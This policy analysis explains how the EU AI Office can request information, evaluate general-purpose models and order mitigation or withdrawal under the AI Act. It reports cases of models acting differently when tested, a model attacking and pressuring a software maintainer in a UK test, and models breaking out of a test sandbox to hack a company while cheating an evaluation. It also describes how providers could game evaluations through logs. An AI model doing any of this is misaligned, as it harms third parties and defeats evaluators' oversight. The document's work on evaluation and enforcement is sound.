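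The AI Office can also check whether the assessment is coherent. This does not require access to the model, because staff can compare the reply with the provider's published safety report, its incident reports, its earlier answers and anything a whistleblower has sent. For instance, a company might state in its safety report that outside experts tested the final model, then supply a contract showing that they tested a version from two months earlier.

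Errors are harder to detect in a document that is complete and consistent, because a request produces only a fuller record of the provider's own work. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other organisations similarly argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computation and evaluation results.

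The AI Office also has to know what to ask. Whether an answer is incomplete depends on the question, so a vague question makes it easy for a company to leave things out legally. Staff who have run dangerous-capability tests will know which details matter, and the scientific panel has contributed questions. But the Office has few safety staff and has sent requests to more than 30 companies. A company with hundreds of researchers can write answers faster than the Office can check them.

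### An evasive answer and the follow-up

For example, a provider might state in its safety report that its new model gives "no meaningful help" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The Commission could then ask the provider to describe, within four weeks, how it tested for this risk and what the results were.

In its nine-page reply to the request, the provider states that it has "a comprehensive testing programme in line with industry practice" and that the model correctly answered 41 percent of a set of expert questions in the final test, below the 50 percent that the provider treats as dangerous. These statements are true, but the provider does not mention how many tests came before the final one or whether the model's safeguards were switched on.

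The Commission could argue that the answer is incomplete because it asked for "the results", in the plural. The provider's lawyers would answer that the company described its testing and reported the test on which it relied. Rather than fight over this, the Commission sends a second request:

- List every test of biological capability that you or a contractor ran on any version of this model, including tests you abandoned.
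- For each test, give the date, the version of the model, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts allowed per question and the result.
- Attach the model's original answers from the final test.

Leaving out a test is now much harder. The provider asks for two extra weeks to collect a contractor's files, and the Commission agrees. The list contains four tests. In two of them, an earlier version without safeguards scored 58 and 61 percent. The provider explains that it then added safeguards and tested the version it meant to release. That may be a good explanation, but the low score of that version depends on the safeguards, so the Commission needs to know how easily a user could get around them.

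The list also shows that the final test allowed one attempt per question. Suppose the model gets a crucial step right in only 3 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one correct answer (1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95). They would still have to recognise it, which might take expertise. The provider's conclusion that the model gives no meaningful help could therefore be wrong, even if its score is accurate and its second reply complete.

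About ten weeks have passed since the first request, and the model has been on sale throughout. The Commission could send a third request asking whether the company ever tested the model with repeated attempts. If the company never did, it will have no document to hand over, and someone will have to run the model to find out what repeated attempts produce.

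## Evaluating the model itself

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself. For the test, the Commission can demand access that no customer has, including to the model's weights (the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves). The Office can therefore investigate questions that the provider never asked. Evaluations also require people who can run difficult experiments on the most capable models, and the Office has few of them.

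### The two grounds for an evaluation

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model for either of two purposes:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, where the information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient";
- to investigate EU-wide systemic risks from a model with systemic risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert about a concrete risk.

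The compliance ground covers every general-purpose model, but in practice the Commission must first have asked for information. Article 92 doesn't define when that information is "insufficient", so a provider might object that the Commission could have asked another question. This objection is weak if the provider has already admitted that it never ran the relevant test, and stronger if the Commission has sent only one vague request before asking for the model's weights.

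The AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without first requesting information or suspecting a breach. The words "in particular" mean that it doesn't need an alert from the scientific panel either, so it could act on a whistleblower's report. But this ground covers only models with systemic risk, whereas the panel can send an alert about a concrete risk from any general-purpose model. If the panel warned about a small model that fell below the computation threshold and hadn't been classified as having systemic risk, the Office would have to send an information request before evaluating it, or the Commission would have to designate it first.

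The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. Article 92 gives the Board no veto and sets no deadline for its opinion. Through the consultation, representatives of 27 governments learn about a planned evaluation, and some of those governments may want to protect a domestic developer.

The Commission can evaluate a model before opening formal proceedings. Its implementing regulation on these procedures expressly allows it to use its investigative powers at that stage, so evidence from an evaluation can help it decide whether to open them.

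Before the Commission requests access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and other procedures for reducing systemic risk. The dialogue is probably more useful here than before a request for documents, because staff who know which tools the provider's own testers use can avoid spending the first weeks of an evaluation rebuilding them.

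### The decision requesting access

AI Office staff can try out a model through an ordinary customer account without using Article 92. For deeper access, the Commission adopts a decision that gives its legal basis, purpose and reasons, sets a deadline, and states the possible fines for refusing.

The implementing regulation, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, adds that the decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. The decision may also set minimum speeds. Without them, a provider could grant access that is too slow to be useful. An evaluator who wants 100 attempts at each of 500 questions needs 50,000 answers, which would take almost five weeks at one answer a minute but less than an hour and a half at ten a second.

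Access may include:

- an API;
- internal access;
- the source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is using it.

The Commission can ask for any level of access that the provider's employees have, and the regulation does not cap access at that level. The main limit is that access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. If the Commission only wants to know how often a chatbot's model refuses dangerous requests, it will have trouble justifying a request for source code.

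The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede" the evaluation. Such constraints could include usage caps and automatic bans on accounts that repeatedly ask about nerve agents. They could arguably also include the model's safeguards, if the evaluation is meant to measure what the model can do without them.

The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the evaluators' work, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. A provider could read every test question in the logs. It could then train the model on those questions or block those prompts, and the model would do better in a second round without being any safer. But providers also use logs to notice misuse. If a criminal took over an evaluator's account while the safeguards were off, the provider might not notice.

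Before the powers took effect, Politico asked whether the Commission was preparing safeguards to keep this access secure. Spokesman Thomas Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no details, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The regulation leaves the arrangements to each decision. For example, evaluators could access the weights on the provider's own servers instead of receiving a copy in Brussels. This protects the weights better against theft, but the evaluators then have to trust the provider's assurance that logging is off.

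### What each level of access can reveal

In black-box testing, an evaluator gives the model an input and sees only the output. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) treats this as the current norm for outside evaluations of general-purpose models and argues for going further. It argues that outside evaluations offer independence and a variety of methods that a developer's internal evaluations often lack.

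The levels of access in the regulation help with different questions:

| Access | What an evaluator can do | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| API with safeguards on | Try the attacks that a customer could try and count how often they work | What the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards |
| API with safeguards off | Measure the underlying ability | Abilities that appear only after further training, or that the model holds back |
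| Weights and internal state | Train the model further and study its internal activity | How the filters and monitoring around the model work |
| Source code | Read how the filters work and look for errors in the provider's own tests | Whether the service that customers use runs the same code |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version customers receive and how well the provider protects it | Why the provider considered the remaining risk acceptable |

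The invented provider in the previous section has a model that gets a crucial step towards a biological weapon right in 3 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them will probably produce at least one correct answer. But an average of 3 percent could also mean that the model always answers 3 percent of the differently worded questions correctly and always fails on the rest. In that case, repeating a question on which it fails would never help. An evaluator with only API access can find out which is true by running each question many times.

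Suppose the evaluators switch the safeguards off and the success rate rises to 30 percent. A user would then need only about nine attempts, instead of 100, for a 95 percent chance of success (1 − 0.7^9 ≈ 0.96). So the safeguards force an attacker to make about 90 extra attempts, which a simple program could do in minutes unless the provider notices and blocks the account. To learn how the provider's monitoring works, the evaluators would need the source code or access to the live service.

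Evaluators who have the weights can train the model on a small set of biology examples and measure how much it improves. This test matters most if customers can do the same through a fine-tuning service, or if someone steals the model. Evaluators can also look for internal activity that suggests the model can produce an answer it is not giving. Methods for reading this activity are still imperfect, so such a finding is better treated as a reason for more tests than as proof.

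With access to the infrastructure, evaluators can check whether they are testing the model that customers use. They could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights on the test server with one from the live service. Without that access, they could at least run the same questions through an ordinary paid account and see whether the answers differ noticeably.

### Choosing outside experts

The Commission may appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI providers and be able to work carefully and objectively. The Commission normally recruits them through an open call and can keep a list of suitable candidates to appoint later without another selection procedure. It can also hire evaluators under the EU's procurement rules. In urgent cases, it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

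When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider, including competitors of the company under evaluation, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. Finally, it must consider its own earlier appointments of the expert. These don't tie the expert to a provider, but the rule may be meant to stop a few evaluators from becoming dependent on the Commission for their income.

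The rule doesn't automatically exclude anyone with a recent contract, because the Commission only has to take the contract into account. This gives it some flexibility in choosing from a small field. Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as even smaller than the AI Office's own small safety unit. The 12-month minimum is rather short, though, because an evaluator whose last contract with a developer ended 13 months ago may well be hoping for another.

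Experts must promise to keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. The Commission must check these protocols before appointing anyone. A university researcher can meet the security requirement by using someone else's secure systems, because the regulation accepts experts who have access to such protocols but none of their own.

The provider can send the Commission reasoned observations if it thinks an expert lacks the necessary independence or skill. These lead to a dismissal only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the point, and even then the Commission may keep the expert. By contrast, a change in the expert's circumstances that casts "serious doubt" on their independence is enough for the Commission to act. The higher bar for providers makes it harder to delay an evaluation by attacking the evaluators, and the regulation doesn't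 suspend the work while the Commission considers an objection. (The clause on dismissal refers to the paragraph on confidentiality instead of the one on objections, which looks like a drafting error.)

The AI Office is separately working on standards for the external evaluators that providers use under Article 55 and the Code of Practice. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring these evaluators on qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which introduces the workshop report, states that evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants broadly welcomed the proposal but asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence.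 The report, published on 21 October, gives only the Office's current views. The scores would not determine whom the Commission can appoint under Article 92, but many organisations would presumably be candidates for both kinds of work.

### How far to trust a result

An evaluation that finds a dangerous ability is usually stronger evidence than one that finds nothing. If evaluators get working attack instructions out of a model, the model can produce them. If they fail, the model may be unable to produce them, or the evaluators may have prompted it badly.

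Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its full ability. It includes finding good prompts, giving the model suitable tools and allowing it enough time and attempts. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. The Commission's evaluators are at a disadvantage because the provider's engineers know the model better and its users have more time. An evaluator may have three weeks, while millions of customers can experiment for as long as the model is on sale.

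An evaluation can also miss dangerous behavior by chance. If a model gives dangerous help in 1 percent of attempts, an evaluator who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 5 percent chance of never getting any (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). Finding none in 300 attempts is therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 1 percent, but it can't distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of 0.2 percent. That difference could matter for a model that answers millions of questions a day.

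Models can also recognise that they are being tested. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. An evaluator who relied on those answers would have misjudged the model's behaviour.

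Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether they have become safer or only behave better when they suspect a test. An evaluator with access to the model's internal state could try to suppress the activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the attacks return. The best option for an evaluator with only API access is to make the test more realistic, which is expensive and has its own risks.

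Those risks became obvious in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they were trying to cheat on the evaluation. So a high score can be misleading too, and evaluators have to read what the model did as well as count its correct answers. They also need a secure test environment, because it would be embarrassing, and possibly quite dangerous, if a model escaped from an evaluation that the Commission had ordered with the safeguards off.

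Someone also has to decide when a model has been tested enough. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers make such judgments themselves, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation, and that nobody requires them to disclose that these are choices. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing how to make them. The Commission would have to make the same judgments in its own evaluations. Article 92 prescribes no tests or passing score, so a provider that dislikes the result is likely to challenge the method.

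### From a capability to a serious concern

The Commission can order a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level. A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge does not establish such concern by itself. The Commission's Joint Research Centre considers traditional capability tests insufficient for evaluating systemic risk and proposes combining them with safety benchmarks, which are still at an early stage.

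In the biological example, the evaluators have found that a patient user can get the crucial step out of the model. They would still have to consider whether someone without training could recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. They would also want to compare the model with a search engine and available older models. If those give the same help, restricting this model would achieve little.

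A trial with volunteers could answer part of this. One group would plan a harmless task of similar difficulty with the model, and another would plan it with only a search engine. Biologists who didn't know which group had used the model would grade the plans. Recruiting enough people and running the trial could easily take months, so the Commission would have to decide whether to wait or to treat the existing test results as substantial enough. The words "serious and substantiated concern" suggest that it doesn't need proof of harm, but nobody has yet tested in court how much evidence it does need.

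The number of users also matters, because a systemic risk must be able to affect the EU as a whole. A fault that leads to mildly bad advice for a few hundred people probably could not meet this requirement, but one that helps a single unusually skilled attacker could if the attacker can damage a power grid. Evaluating the model alone may not show how many people use it in a risky way, so the Commission would need to combine the evaluation results with the provider's usage data, which it can request under Article 91.

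### Staff, money and expertise

Few people could run such evaluations. Stan reported in late July 2026 that the unit responsible had 36 people. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a Commission official's figure of 38 in the AI safety team, out of 145 staff across the AI Office. Another 34 worked on regulation and compliance. Different dates or ways of counting could explain the small difference between 36 and 38.

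Not everyone in the safety team can spend their time testing models, because the team is also a natural place to send alerts, incident reports and the technical parts of the replies from more than 30 companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, said about 35 people were working on enforcement and told Soares that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

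The AI Office's planned extra staff were not in place when enforcement began. Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed 38 extra posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, instead described the Office as expanding with 38 people who would begin monitoring companies. Soares's account is more plausible, since Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* also puts about 40 new positions in 2027. They would be spread across the safety and compliance units, which together had 71 people.

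The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. If the Commission fills all the new posts, the two units will have about 110 people in 2027, some of whom will work on AI systems rather than models. Adding the remaining 50 would require further budget increases, and the Commission would have to recruit people who could probably earn far more at the companies they supervise.

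The AI Office struggled to hire even before it had enforcement powers. Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared it with the UK AI Security Institute, which was set up outside much of the usual government bureaucracy. The institute started with £100 million, more than double the Office's €46.5 million, and at least two of the Office's staff moved there that year. But the institute has no power comparable to the Office's to demand access to a model, so it depended on developers' goodwill.

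The Commission can buy some of the missing expertise. In July 2025, Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels* described a €9 million project under the EU's Digital Europe Programme to strengthen the AI Office's capacity to evaluate models and monitor compliance. Contractors can build tests in advance, which would save time once an evaluation starts. They are less useful for interpreting surprising results, because the Office needs its own staff who understand the tests well enough to disagree with the contractor. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor appointed as chief scientific adviser, should help with that, though one adviser cannot supervise many evaluations at once.

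Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen addressed doubts about the Office's capacity in reply to a question from Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. According to Agence Europe, she said that most staff had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", though the wording leaves unclear whether this referred to the whole Office or only its safety unit. She added that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supported the Commission department to which the Office belongs.

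This is a fairly good answer for cyber risk, where the staff's background matches the problem, but it is less reassuring for biological weapons, where the Office would need people with laboratory experience. The criticism continued in the autumn, when Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays this remark and a New York Times report that the Office was still building the technical know-how it needs.

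### Access without Article 92

The Commission had not announced any Article 92 evaluation by early December 2026. Stanciuc reports that the spokesperson's statement about OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned only requests for information, so an evaluation of either company's models by then is very unlikely. The statement does not cover other companies, and the Commission has no obvious duty to announce an evaluation when it starts one.

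EU officials have obtained some access by asking. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access before the powers took effect, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with its Claude Mythos model. Regnier said at the time that the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once enforcement started in August. In September a spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

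Voluntary access is quicker to arrange and may be all that ENISA needs to learn how the models could threaten European networks. It has clear weaknesses as a check on a provider's self-assessment, because the company can set the conditions, keep its logs on and refuse to switch off the safeguards, and there is no Article 92 decision that ENISA can hold it to. ENISA's tests also concern cybersecurity, so they are unlikely to reveal much about biological risk or manipulation.

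Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office has invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. If "embedded" means that evaluators work inside a company for long periods, they would already know its tools when a problem appeared and could start testing within days. But they would also depend on the company's cooperation every day, and might find it harder to write a damning report about people they work with.

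## Orders to mitigate, restrict, withdraw or recall

A model that an evaluation shows to be dangerous stays on sale unless someone acts. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to correct a breach, reduce a risk or take the model off the EU market. No such order is known as of early December 2026, so lawyers still have to work out the limits of the power from the article's wording, which is short and rather odd in places.

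According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider:

- (a) take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- (c) restrict the supply of the model on the EU market, withdraw the model or recall it.

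### Compliance measures and the missing Article 55

The Commission can use point (a) against missing paperwork and neglected copyright duties. For example, it could give a provider a month to publish its summary of training data, or tell a company outside the EU to appoint the representative that Article 54 requires.

But point (a) omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. If a provider has never tested whether its most capable model can help with cyberattacks, or keeps the weights on a badly protected server, the Commission cannot use point (a) to make it fix the problem. It can fine the provider for the breach, and the prospect of a fine may be enough to change the provider's behaviour. It can also use point (a) to demand complete technical documentation, which must include the results of evaluations. That could reveal a missing test but would not oblige the provider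 to run it.

The omission may be deliberate. Legislators may have wanted the Commission to establish a risk before interfering with how a company makes its model safe. However, Recital 164 (reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page) states that compliance with "the obligations" should be enforceable through requests for measures, with no exception for Article 55. A court can use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but not to add an item to a clear list. Point (a) is fairly clear, and the 2026 amendments did not change it.

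As a result, the AI Office has to find the danger itself before it can order a provider to reduce the risk. Proof that the provider assessed its model badly is not enough.

### When the Commission can request mitigation

A mitigation request under point (b) requires an evaluation "carried out in accordance with Article 92". A provider's own alarming test results do not meet this condition, even if the provider shares them openly. Neither do the tests that the EU's cybersecurity agency is running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, or an incident in which a model has already broken into another company's systems. In each case, the AI Office would have to consult the AI Board and run its own evaluation before the Commission could request mitigation.

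That evaluation could be short, because Article 92 sets no minimum number of tests. If a whistleblower supplied prompts that make a model write code for cyberattacks, the Office could rerun them and get its own result within days. A provider that dismissed this as a formality would still have to explain why the prompts worked.

Mitigation could mean better filters, closer monitoring, identity checks on customers or further training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Article 93 does not specify whether the Commission may choose the technique or only the result. The Commission would usually do better to set only the result, because the provider's engineers know the model best and the provider could not blame the Commission's technique if the fix failed.

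### The conditions for taking a model off the market

Point (c) sets no condition beyond "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, it would allow the Commission to request a recall without an evaluation, a serious concern or an earlier request for a milder measure. The most drastic measures would then require the least evidence, which the legislature probably did not intend.

On a strict reading, withdrawal is a harsher form of mitigation, so it must meet the same conditions and also requires a reason why mitigation is not enough. Lawfare describes the Commission's powers as designed to escalate, with market measures reserved for the most extreme case. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) similarly mentions these measures for "serious cases". Other EU product rules also start with milder measures. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on product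 checks, national authorities first require a company to correct a fault, then take the product off the market if the company does not act or the problem persists.

The strict reading has awkward consequences. If every withdrawal required a completed evaluation, a provider could keep a dangerous model on sale by refusing access to it and accepting a fine. The Commission could also never withdraw a less capable model, even if its provider ignored compliance requests for years, because point (b) concerns only systemic risk.

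A literal reading avoids both problems by treating point (c) as independent. The legislature put the evaluation requirement in point (b) and left it out of point (c). It also could have made withdrawal under point (c) depend on a failed correction, as it did for high-risk AI systems with missing paperwork, which the summary on the European Commission's *Article 83* page shows. But on this reading the Commission would only need to show that withdrawal was necessary and appropriate for some purpose, without identifying anything wrong with the model.

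A middle reading seems the most convincing. Recital 164 presents restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce the Act's obligations, alongside mitigation of "identified systemic risks". The Commission would therefore need to show a breach or an identified systemic risk, but it could use any good evidence and would not have to try a milder measure that was bound to fail. For example, it could request the withdrawal of a model whose provider had blocked an evaluation. The EU courts have not had to choose between these readings because there is no known order for them to review.

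The principle of proportionality makes the choice of reading matter less. Under EU law, a measure must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary and not impose a burden that is excessive for the benefit. So even on the literal reading, the Commission would have to explain why mitigation would not be enough. It would almost certainly be excessive to withdraw a model because its training summary was a week late, but probably not to withdraw one that helps people attack power grids after its provider had twice failed to repair the safeguards. In the second case, the Commission would want an evaluation as evidence even if the law did not require one.

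### Why the Act uses the word "request"

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. Recital 164 also describes compliance as "enforceable" through such requests. Cornelißen, writing in German, describes the power as one to order measures.

The word "request" may reflect the fact that only the provider can retrain its model or change how its servers run it. It also reflects a legal difference from the rules for AI systems, which *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes alongside Article 93. If a company does not correct a dangerous AI system in time, the national authority must itself take measures to prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall it. For a model, the Commission requests the measure and relies on the provider to carry it out.

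Article 93 does not let the Commission order a cloud company or an internet provider to block a model. The EU's general product law gives national authorities a similar power over websites, as a last resort against a serious risk, but Article 94 of the AI Act carries over only that law's procedural rights. The Commission could perhaps use its separate powers over AI systems against a provider's own chatbot, but this would not stop the provider from supplying the model to other companies.

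A request is therefore likely to work well against a company with large European sales and less well against one with no staff, assets or paying customers in the EU.

### From structured dialogue to binding commitments

The AI Office prefers to try dialogue first, so it will probably open a structured dialogue before most requests for measures. There, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. If the Commission is satisfied, it can make the commitments binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its conduct, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

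Both sides have reasons to settle. The provider avoids an order and can propose a fix that suits its own systems, and the Commission must take the commitments into account when setting any later fine. The Commission gets a result sooner. More importantly, it may be able to obtain by agreement something it could not yet order, because Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission requests mitigation but not before it accepts commitments.

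The Commission could accept a commitment that is too vague to enforce. Almost any change would satisfy a commitment to "strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse". A better commitment would name the model versions it covers, set a maximum success rate for a defined set of attacks and a deadline for meeting it, and let the AI Office repeat the test. Article 93 does not require the Commission to consult outsiders, who might spot weaknesses in a draft. In competition cases, by contrast, the Commission must publish a summary of the proposed commitments and invite comments.

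It is also unclear whether the Commission can fine a provider for breaking a binding commitment. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but the provider could argue that it offered the commitment itself and the Commission never requested it. The Commission could respond that breaking a binding decision infringes the Act. Competition law, by contrast, expressly allows fines for broken commitments.

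The Commission has a safer option if it opened formal proceedings and closed them because of the commitments. Its implementing regulation on these procedures lets it reopen the proceedings if the provider does not respect the commitments, if the closing decision was based on incomplete or misleading information, or if the systemic risks change significantly. The last ground matters because commitments designed for a model in March could be inadequate by September if the provider has since given the model new tools or users have found a new way around its filters.

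### The provider's procedural rights

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the general product law, with the necessary changes. Before the Commission requests a measure, it must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. It must state the exact grounds, send the measure to the provider without delay, and explain how and by when the provider can challenge it.

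The Commission can skip the hearing if the matter is too urgent, for reasons of health, safety or another public interest that the law protects. It must then hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. (A separate power allows urgent provisional orders before formal proceedings open.)

Ten working days is a short time to answer a technical evaluation, since a provider might need to reproduce several hundred tests to check whether the evaluators made a mistake. The Commission can allow more time, and would be sensible to do so if the model is not causing immediate harm. A provider that had no fair chance to check the results would have a good argument in court.

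A provider facing withdrawal has fewer detailed procedural rules to rely on than one facing a fine. The implementing regulation covers evaluations and proceedings that could lead to fines, and it gives a provider access to the Commission's file only after the Commission has sent preliminary findings in such proceedings. Because the regulation also allows the Commission to request measures before opening those proceedings, a provider could have to answer a proposed withdrawal without this right to see the file. It could still invoke the general right of access to one's file in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The difference in procedural protection is hard to justify, since losing the whole European market could easily cost a company more than the maximum fine.

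Companies that depend on the model have no right to be heard under Article 94, even if a withdrawal would shut down their main product. The Commission could consult them anyway, and it would need to know about the damage to them to judge whether the measure was proportionate.

### What withdrawal and recall mean for a model

The definition of "making available on the market" on the European Commission's *Article 3* page expressly covers the supply of general-purpose AI models in the EU, so it fits restriction well. Restricting that supply means limiting who can get the model, what they can get or on what terms.

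Withdrawal and recall are harder to apply to general-purpose AI models, because the Act defines them only for AI systems. Withdrawal is any measure intended to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure intended to get a system back from its deployers (those who use it for professional purposes), take it out of service or disable its use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the 2026 amendments left these definitions limited to systems.

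Article 93 refers to withdrawing or recalling "the model", so the obvious solution is to read "model" into each definition. Withdrawal then means stopping further supply, and recall means taking back or disabling a model that people already have. The reference to disabling is helpful for software. The general product law defines recall only as achieving the return of a product, which suits physical goods better than a file that someone can copy.

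The reference to deployers is less helpful because a deployer uses an AI system, while a model often goes first to a company that builds a system with it. A recall limited to deployers could miss that company's copy, so the Commission should list everyone the provider must recover the model from.

The measures differ according to how people get the model:

| Access to the model | Restriction | Withdrawal | Recall |
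|---|---|---|---|
| On the provider's servers | Switch off a function or admit only approved customers | Stop supplying the model in the EU | Close any remaining EU accounts |
| Inside another company's product | Forbid certain uses or accept no new business customers | Stop supplying the model to companies for the EU market | Have companies disable the copies they hold |
| As downloadable weights | Limit official downloads and stop adding features | End official distribution in the EU | Ask people to delete their copies |

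### Models on the provider's servers

A model that runs only on its provider's computers is the easiest to control. The provider can change a filter, remove the model's internet access or disconnect a customer without anyone else's cooperation. Cornelißen notes that a restriction could make certain versions or functions unavailable in the EU, and cites the US blocks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as an example of how quickly access can disappear.

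Withdrawal and recall are almost the same for a model that customers use only through the provider's servers, because they have no copy to return once the provider stops answering requests. The Commission would still need to specify whether the provider must disconnect existing customers or only turn away new ones. Otherwise, a provider might argue that "withdrawal" let it keep serving the millions of people who already had accounts.

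The order would apply only to the EU market, so the provider could continue to offer the model elsewhere. It would have to use geoblocking, which means refusing service to users who appear to be in the EU. Providers usually judge location by the IP address, the billing address and the country of the payment card. A user can disguise an IP address with a virtual private network (VPN) in a few minutes, but a foreign payment card is harder to get.

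The AI Act does not specify how effective the blocking must be. The general product law treats an online offer as made in the EU if the seller directs its activities to a member state by any means. By analogy, a provider that blocked European addresses, refused European cards and stopped advertising in Europe could argue that it no longer supplied the EU market, even if a few determined users got through. That argument would be weak if the provider blocked the addresses but kept billing companies in Paris.

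Geoblocking works better against some dangers than others. Blocking a chatbot that manipulates vulnerable users in Europe protects most of the Europeans at risk, but blocking a model there that helps criminals attack hospitals does little to stop someone outside Europe from using it to attack a hospital in Lyon. In that case, the Commission might achieve more by requesting a mitigation measure that the provider would apply worldwide, because most companies would rather run one set of safeguards than two.

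### Models inside other companies' products

Many people use a general-purpose model without knowing it, through a product such as a customer-service chatbot or a program that summarises patient records. If the product sends requests to the provider's servers, withdrawing the model cuts off access immediately, and the product may stop working.

If the provider has given a company a copy of the model to run on its own computers, a recall depends on the contract and the technology. The provider may be able to cancel a licence key that the software checks every day. Otherwise it has to ask the company to delete the copy and confirm that it has done so. The Commission cannot use Article 93 to make the company cooperate, because the article covers only model providers.

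Switching to another model can be simple for a tool that drafts marketing emails, but the developer of a patient-records program would have to check that the replacement did not omit allergies or confuse doses, which could take months. Cornelißen advises developers to write their software so that they can change models through a setting, without rebuilding the product, and suggests that project managers rehearse a move to a second provider or to a model they host themselves. Larger companies will find these preparations easier than small start-ups will.

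The Commission can reduce the damage by phasing a withdrawal. It could request that the provider stop taking new customers at once, disconnect public chatbots within a week and give hospitals three months. Such exceptions make an order easier to defend as proportionate, but each one leaves some access open. A hospital program that accepts only patient records adds little risk of misuse, but one with a general chat window could give a staff member the same dangerous help as the original model.

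### Downloadable weights

Some providers publish their model's weights for anyone to download. To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, they must use a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model freely, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. People can then lawfully pass on copies without the provider's knowledge.

Recall largely fails for these models because the provider usually doesn't know who has a copy, can't disable it remotely and may have no legal right to demand its return. Even if 99 percent of 20,000 downloaders deleted a model on request, 200 copies would remain, and anyone holding one could put the model back online. A provider with a more restrictive licence could at least cancel it and take known users to court, but that would be unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

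Mitigation has a similar weakness. The provider can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it, and people who have the weights can often remove the safeguards with further training.

Restriction could still reduce the number of people using the model. The provider could remove its official download page, stop offering the model on its own servers, end technical support and warn users of the danger. Most businesses would probably switch to another model, since few want to explain to customers why they rely on one that the Commission has acted against. Casual users would have to look for a copy elsewhere. Having fewer users would help with risks that grow with use, such as mass-produced fraud, but would help much less with a biological attack, which might need only one capable user.

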